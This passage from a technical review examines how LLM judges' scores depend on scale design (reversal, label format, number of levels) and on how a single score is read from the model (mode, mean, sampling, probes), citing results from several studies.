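| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Reversal lowered the match rate in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On SummEval, most judges were least sensitive to reversal when they checked a summary's facts against the article, and more sensitive when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when the judge can check them against a text, though they note exceptions such as safety, which has fairly explicit criteria but was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark.

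Kim and colleagues propose averaging the normal and the converted reversed scores, which raised the item-level correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040. But averaging any two runs cancels some random error and breaks ties. For a fairer test, they compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open-weight judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases.

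In the same comparison, reversing the scale changed many individual scores but had little effect on how well the judges' ordering of answers agreed with people's. On SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings of 2,780 answers, two reversed runs came within 0.01 of two normal runs on Kendall's tau for all four judges. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o mini, the most sensitive judge on SummEval.

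### Rubric order and score labels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the meaning of each level on a 1-5 scale but changed the order of the descriptions or replaced the digits. These are averages for five judges on BiGGen-Bench, from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4o:

| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
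| None | | 0.532 |
| Descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 30.7% | 0.548 |
| Descriptions in random order | 28.5% | 0.530 |
| Letters A to E | 23.8% | 0.527 |
| Roman numerals | 24.0% | 0.520 |

Some of these scores would have changed anyway. When Kim and colleagues repeated a prompt on the same benchmark, up to 19% of a judge's scores changed. Small models were less stable. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 46% of Qwen3 8B's scores and 24% of GPT-4o's.

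Replacing the digits with letters slightly lowered the correlation with human scores. It should have raised the correlation if judges' preferences for particular digits were a major source of disagreement with people. Judges can also prefer particular letters, so the test isn't conclusive, but it gives no sign that digits are especially harmful. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional labels or a descending order because these helped particular judges. Descending order raised the average correlation by 0.016 on BiGGen-Bench, but by only 0.002 on FLASK, their other dataset with human scores.

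### Unclear levels and several acceptable scores

A number can also influence a judge because the prompt doesn't define it clearly. If the prompt describes only the ends of the scale, the judge has to infer the difference between a 3 and a 4. In that case, the remedy is to describe the levels better.

Definitions helped in two experiments described earlier. They improved search rankings in the work of Zhuang and colleagues, especially with two labels, and longer explanations reduced the errors that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found on the -3 to 3 scale. But judges can still be sensitive to the numbers when the levels are described. BiGGen-Bench describes all five levels for each question, while the SummEval prompt used by Kim and colleagues describes only the ends. Reversing the scale lowered the match rate by 1 to 24 percentage points on BiGGen-Bench and by 3 to 25 points on SummEval. This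 comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of text.

A reference answer in the prompt can also clarify what a score means. Li, Dou and colleagues found that judges agreed best with people when the reference answer was labeled a 5. When it was labeled 1 to 4, agreement was lower, and several judges tended to give the same score as the label.

Even when the scores are clearly described, more than one can be reasonable for the same answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. Suppose a person's assessment of an answer fits either a 3 or a 4, and so does a judge's. If the person gives a 3 and the judge gives a 4, their scores differ although their assessments are the same. A number preference that only decides such cases would lower exact agreement without making the judge's assessments worse.

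*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* studied 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method selects the judge that best matches people who had to pick a single option. Judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with ratings that allowed several acceptable options. The study compared ways of collecting ratings, so it doesn't show whether indeterminacy, where more than one rating is acceptable, does more harm on longer scales.

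An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* includes a simulation relevant to pass/fail scoring, in which raters sometimes found both "yes" and "no" reasonable. When the scale had a "maybe" for those cases, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a scale without "maybe".

### Number preferences on longer scales

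If number preferences explain why finer scales do worse, those preferences must cause more damage as levels are added. Most of these experiments can't test this because Asato and colleagues, Fujinuma, and Li, Dou and colleagues all used scales with five or six levels.

Kim and colleagues included one ten-level benchmark, MT-Bench. At least five of their seven judges were more sensitive to reversal on it than on any five-level benchmark, and Gemma's match rate fell by 33 percentage points. However, a small shift in judgment changes more exact scores on a longer scale, even if the judge is no more sensitive.

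Sato and colleagues tested three scales on the same texts, which is a more direct comparison. These are average Pearson correlations with human scores for their four aligned models:

| Scale | English-German translations | Grammar corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1-5 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0-9 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1-100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Clustering, measured by kurtosis, was higher on the 0-9 scale than on the 1-5 scale in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, but higher on the 1-100 scale than on the 0-9 scale in only five. The longer scales, however, agreed with people slightly better on translations and worse on grammar corrections. Sato and colleagues conclude that developers should tune the range for each model and task. They report that the best range usually beat their other corrections, but they picked it after seeing the results, which makes its advantage look larger than it would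 be on new data.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a preference of fixed strength does more harm on a finer scale. Suppose the evidence about an answer follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, and the judge outputs its most probable score. On a 0-100 scale, doubling the weight of 85 pulls in every answer within

$$10\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 12$$

points of it. On a five-level scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, doubling the weight of 75 pulls in every answer within 15 points, compared with 12.5 points without the preference. The preferred number thus absorbs slightly fewer answers on the finer scale, where the judge can still separate the rest.

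Models' number preferences would make a fine scale worse than a coarse one only if they were stronger on the fine scale. The sharp peaks at 90 and 95 in the scores from Stureborg and colleagues suggest that they may be. Researchers could measure this directly with the random-number test, by asking the same model for a number from 1 to 5 and then one from 1 to 100.

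## What is lost when a single number is read from the model

A preference for one number can change a judge's most probable score while barely moving its weighted average. So some of the noise blamed on fine scales may arise when a developer reduces the score distribution to one number, even if the judgment behind it is sound. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two answers:

| Answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mode | Mean |
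|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 7 | 6.8 |
| B | 0% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 7 | 7.4 |

Taking the mode gives the two answers the same score. Sampling one score for each at temperature 1 puts B ahead 52% of the time, A ahead 18% of the time, and ties them the other 30%. Taking the mean always puts B ahead. If people also prefer B, a developer can improve the judge's agreement with them by changing how the score is read from the model, without changing the scale.

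The best way to read a single score from a judge depends on how agreement is measured. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge's probabilities match how often people give each score, the mean score has the smallest average squared error and the most probable score, the mode, has the highest exact agreement. A developer who tests a judge by exact agreement therefore has a reason to use the mode, even though it can give the same score to answers that the judge's probabilities distinguish.

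### The origin of the weighted average

Among LLM judges, the mean readout goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), whose prompt was the baseline for the CheckEval checklists. *G-EVAL* found that one score, such as 3 on a 1-5 scale, often dominated the results, and that models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. It therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

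G-Eval estimated GPT-4's mean score by sampling 20 scores at temperature 1, because the model's token probabilities weren't available. On SummEval, weighting each possible score by its probability raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

For GPT-4, however, Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues argue that ties had inflated the higher figure, and a rough calculation supports them. Assume that they used tau-b and that the weighted scores almost never tied. Weighting then improved tau-a if the unweighted scores tied more than

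$$1 - \left(\frac{0.418}{0.446}\right)^2 \approx 12\%$$

of pairs. Even a judge that uses five levels equally often ties 20%.

### Variation between runs

Girrbach and colleagues drew ten scores for each answer at temperature 0.7 to measure how much sampled scores vary. The most consistent of their twelve judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. Prometheus 2 7B and Llama 3 8B did so 40% to 50% of the time. Because most scores fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale, a change of one point could easily reverse the order of two answers.

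Stureborg and colleagues found that repeated GPT-4 ratings of the same summaries agreed less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587) than ratings by different human experts (0.659), although one would expect a single judge to be more consistent than a group. The GPT-4 figure depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, almost every run would give the same score, so alpha would approach 1 even if the judge's assessments were no better.

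Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, found that coarse scales increased this variation for most judges, although advocates of such scales expect them to reduce it. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models with 7 billion parameters, sampling five scores per text at temperature 1 for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. For every judge except Mistral 7B, repeated judgments generally agreed less on a yes/no scale, and on a five-level scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", than on numeric 1-5 and 1-10 scales.

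This result can be compatible with Arize's finding that binary verdicts are steadier, though the two seem to conflict. In the rounding model, using fewer levels raised exact agreement but lowered chance-corrected agreement when near misses earned partial credit. Lee, Hong and Thorne used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can give partial credit for near misses on numeric scales.

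The result for the "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" scale is harder to explain this way, because that scale has as many levels as the 1-5 scale. The verbal labels may have made these judges less consistent. But all five models are small or old by current standards, so the finding may not apply to newer ones.

### Comparing the mean with the mode

Decoding at temperature 0 removes most of the variation between runs but still gives answers A and B the same score. Wang and colleagues compared this readout, which is the mode, with the mean in 120 cases, covering four judges, three judging formats, prompts with and without a written explanation, and five sets of questions. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them.

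Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode in single-answer scoring, because the mode discards differences in quality that are present in the judges' score distributions. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without an explanation, the two answers had the same mode in 17% of RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the right answer in 72% of those pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip. That should raise accuracy by about 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected gain was 6.7 points and the actual gain was 7.1.

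Wang and colleagues then increased the number of levels from 9 to 99. They also tested the median and a rounded mean, which can take only the whole numbers on the scale, like the mode. The table shows accuracy in percent, without written explanations:

| Readout, 9 → 99 levels | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 → 81.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 72.2 → 72.0 | 71.9 → 75.1 |
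| Median | 84.6 → 85.2 | 80.2 → 81.5 | 73.6 → 76.5 | 73.9 → 80.1 |
| Rounded mean | 85.2 → 86.5 | 80.2 → 82.7 | 75.0 → 78.5 | 75.0 → 80.7 |
| Mean | 88.0 → 86.7 | 83.2 → 82.9 | 79.3 → 79.3 | 81.5 → 81.3 |

With GPT-4o, a researcher would conclude that the finer scale reduces agreement with human preference when reading the mode, but increases it when reading the rounded mean. The unrounded mean doesn't need extra levels because it can already take fractional values. With 99 levels, rounding changes the mean so little that the rounded mean performs almost as well as the unrounded one.

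The extra levels reduced ties only for some ways of reading the score. On RewardBench, ties fell from 16% to 3% of pairs with GPT-4o's rounded mean but rose from 17% to 20% with its mode.

GPT-4o's mean lost 1.3 points on RewardBench, possibly because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. On the 99-level scale, the scores among those tokens covered 88% of the probability on average. Llama ran locally, so all its probabilities were available, and its mean lost no accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, coverage exceeded 99% and the mean's accuracy was 87.4% on both scales.

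The explanation also reversed the result for GPT-4o's mode, whose accuracy rose with the finer scale from 85.1% to 86.1% on RewardBench and from 81.9% to 83.8% on MT-Bench. In these tests, a finer scale noticeably lowered accuracy for only one judge, mainly when it scored immediately and the researchers took the mode as its score.

Liu, James and colleagues tested six small open judges on five scoring ranges, from 1-3 to 1-100. The mean of a judge's score distribution usually correlated better with human ratings than the mode did. The researchers excluded runs in which the correlation was undefined, such as those where a judge gave every text the same score. This probably favored the mode, which is more likely to produce such runs.

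Each of the five ranges did best in at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and none was best overall. In a separate test, choosing the scoring method for each combination on one set of texts gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.187 on new texts, barely above the 0.181 from always using 1-10 with the mean. Always using 1-5 with the mean gave 0.149. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257, so most of the apparent benefit of a tuned scale didn't carry over to new texts.

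### Why the mode depends on the number of levels

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues treat the judge's assessment of quality as a continuous distribution that the scale cuts into intervals. Each score's probability is the total probability within its interval, and a coarser scale has wider intervals. If the distribution has several peaks, the most probable score can fall in a tall, narrow peak on a fine scale but in a low, broad one on a coarse scale.

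For example, suppose that on a 99-level scale a judge gives 60 a probability of 15%, each number from 78 to 88 a probability of 5%, and each number from 67 to 77 about 2.7%. The mode is 60. Now merge the 99 numbers into nine blocks of 11:

| Block | Probability |
|---|---|
| 56-66 | 15% |
| 67-77 | 30% |
| 78-88 | **55%** |

After merging, the mode is the block from 78 to 88. If every number in a block is counted as the block's midpoint, the mean hardly changes, going from 76.3 to 76.4.

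Wang and colleagues prove that cutting a distribution into intervals moves the median by at most half a level and the rounded mean by at most one. The mode has no such limit, even when the underlying distribution is smooth. The proof assumes that the judge's distributions on the fine and coarse scales come from exactly the same assessment, which may not hold for real judges.

Their measurements fit the theory. They measured how far each distribution was from having a single peak by calculating the probability needed to fill its valleys, as a share of the total after filling. For GPT-4o on RewardBench without explanations, this share rose from 0.8% on a 9-level scale to 41% on a 99-level scale. Much of that comes from a preference for round numbers. On MT-Bench, with explanations, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for the numbers next to them.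 The 19 multiples of 5 therefore received about two thirds of the probability, so the mode is nearly always one of them.

### How a written explanation narrows the distribution

A judge that writes an explanation before its score bases the score partly on that explanation. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error. In half of the explanations the judge could write, it notices the error and gives a 4, and in the other half it misses the error and gives an 8. The mean score across all explanations is 6. But once the judge has written one explanation, nearly all the probability falls on either 4 or 8, so the probability-weighted average is close to that score instead of 6.

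In the RewardBench tests by Wang and colleagues, writing an explanation reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distributions from 0.82 to 0.31 points on the 1-9 scale, and Llama's from 0.81 to 0.48. Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of single-answer scores by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the distribution, but by 1.4 points when it was the mode. Nearly all of the gain with the mean came from the three small judges, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 points.

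A judge can recover some of the lost spread by writing several different explanations. Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten GPT-3.5 outputs per summary at different temperatures. Prompts that asked for reasoning before the score did better as the temperature rose to about 0.5, then leveled off or did worse. The researchers suggest that a higher temperature produces more varied explanations, whose errors partly cancel out. But a single score at temperature 0 without reasoning did better than the best of these averages.

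*G-EVAL* also uses written reasoning, but the model writes general evaluation steps for each criterion and then outputs only a score for each text. Including these steps raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation from 0.500 to 0.514. The steps describe how to evaluate any summary, so the model hasn't written an assessment of a particular summary before scoring it.

Much less is known about models that reason at length by default. Their scores still vary between runs, as Kim and colleagues found when they repeated prompts in their scale-reversal experiment. The effect of reasoning on reliability seems to depend on how strong the judge is. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that weaker models such as Qwen3 30B became much less consistent on hard cases without explicit reasoning, while a few top models stayed stable or improved slightly. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark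 for judges that process images as well as text, found a clear benefit from reasoning for models with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning had little effect on one model with about 30 billion, and slightly worsened another's judgments on open-ended tasks.

These results don't show how reasoning affects the spread of scores for a single answer. Across many answers, reasoning models differ widely in how much of the scale they use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had them score attempted solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while Qwen3 models gave most solutions scores near 10.

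### Other ways to read the judgment

Girrbach and colleagues compared the usual 1-10 output with three readouts that use information inside the model. One is the weighted average. Another is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The third is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize better answers from the model's activations just before it writes the rating. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on ten collections of answer pairs labeled by people or GPT-4, with ties in the 1-10 output broken at random. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't test.

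| Judge | 1-10 output | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

For the first four judges, the probability of "yes" was about as accurate as a score from 1 to 10, within four points either way. So a yes-or-no question can rank texts nearly as well as a ten-level scale if the developer reads the probability instead of the verdict.

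The weighted average did best for three judges, but on MT-Bench, where people chose the better answers, it improved their accuracy by only two or three points. It failed for the other two judges. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, didn't follow the prompts that ask for an immediate number or "yes". Qwen3 14B did worse with the weighted average than with its ordinary output, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. So a developer should check the weighted average against some human judgments before relying on it.

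Girrbach and colleagues also correlated the scores from each readout with ratings of single answers. The weighted average and the 1-10 output both had Pearson correlations of about 0.6 for Selene, Llama and Phi-4. The probability of "yes" reached only 0.52 to 0.53, because most values were close to 0 or 1. Rescaling these values to another range can't improve a Pearson correlation, but converting them to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, might, because it spreads out the extreme values without changing their order. The researchers don't report trying this.

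Probes can recover information that the model's output probabilities miss, as they did for Qwen3 and Prometheus, but they require access to the model's activations and thousands of training pairs. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on pairs labeled by GPT-4 and, as a cheaper alternative, on pairs where they assumed a strong model's answer was better than a weak model's. Average accuracy was almost the same with both. On a harder task, ranking 22 models' answers to the same prompt, the Phi-4 probe trained on GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.43 with GPT-5 mini's ranking, and the one trained on strong and weak models' answers had a correlation of 0.33. The weighted average had a correlation of 0.42.

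A score distribution also shows how uncertain the judge is, which the mean alone doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's distributions were somewhat wider for answers on which people disagreed. On a dataset of human ratings from 0 to 4, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's scores and the spread of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness. Lowering the mean when much of the probability fell on low scores also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4%.

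### Averaging repeated scores

Many current judges don't provide probabilities. In the tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the LLM judges returned only a verdict and an explanation, and one, Luna, ran only at temperature 1. A single output from a judge like Luna is a random draw, so the only way to estimate its mean score is to sample repeatedly.

Sampling one score each for answers A and B from the start of this discussion gives the right order 67% of the time, counting a tie as half right. Averaging five scores per answer raises this to about 86%, and averaging 20 raises it to about 98%. Each extra score takes more compute, especially if the judge writes out its reasoning every time. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* used 64 calls for every candidate solution.

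At temperature 0, repeated outputs are nearly identical, so averaging them achieves little. At temperatures between 0 and 1, sampling uses a sharper distribution than the model's own, so the average can differ from the mean calculated from the model's probabilities.

Lee, Hong and Thorne found that averaging five scores raised the correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's ratings in 19 of 20 combinations of judge and criterion, and left it unchanged in the other. The average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.33 for Tulu 2 but only from 0.55 to 0.57 for Mistral, whose repeated scores already agreed well. Zephyr gained only 0.03, and they attribute this small gain to its low consistency. But averaging removes random variation, so an inconsistent judge should gain more, and Zephyr's result remains unexplained.

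Averaging can't remove an error that appears in every score, and it helps less when errors are correlated, as with overlapping checks in a rubric. Using different models should make the errors less correlated, but Liu, James and colleagues found that the errors of their six judges still had an average correlation of 0.78. At that correlation, averaging all six reduces the error variance by only about 19%, and averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would reduce it by 22%.

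*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of such an error. Its LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55% of the time. Running that judge more times would only give a more precise estimate of its bias.
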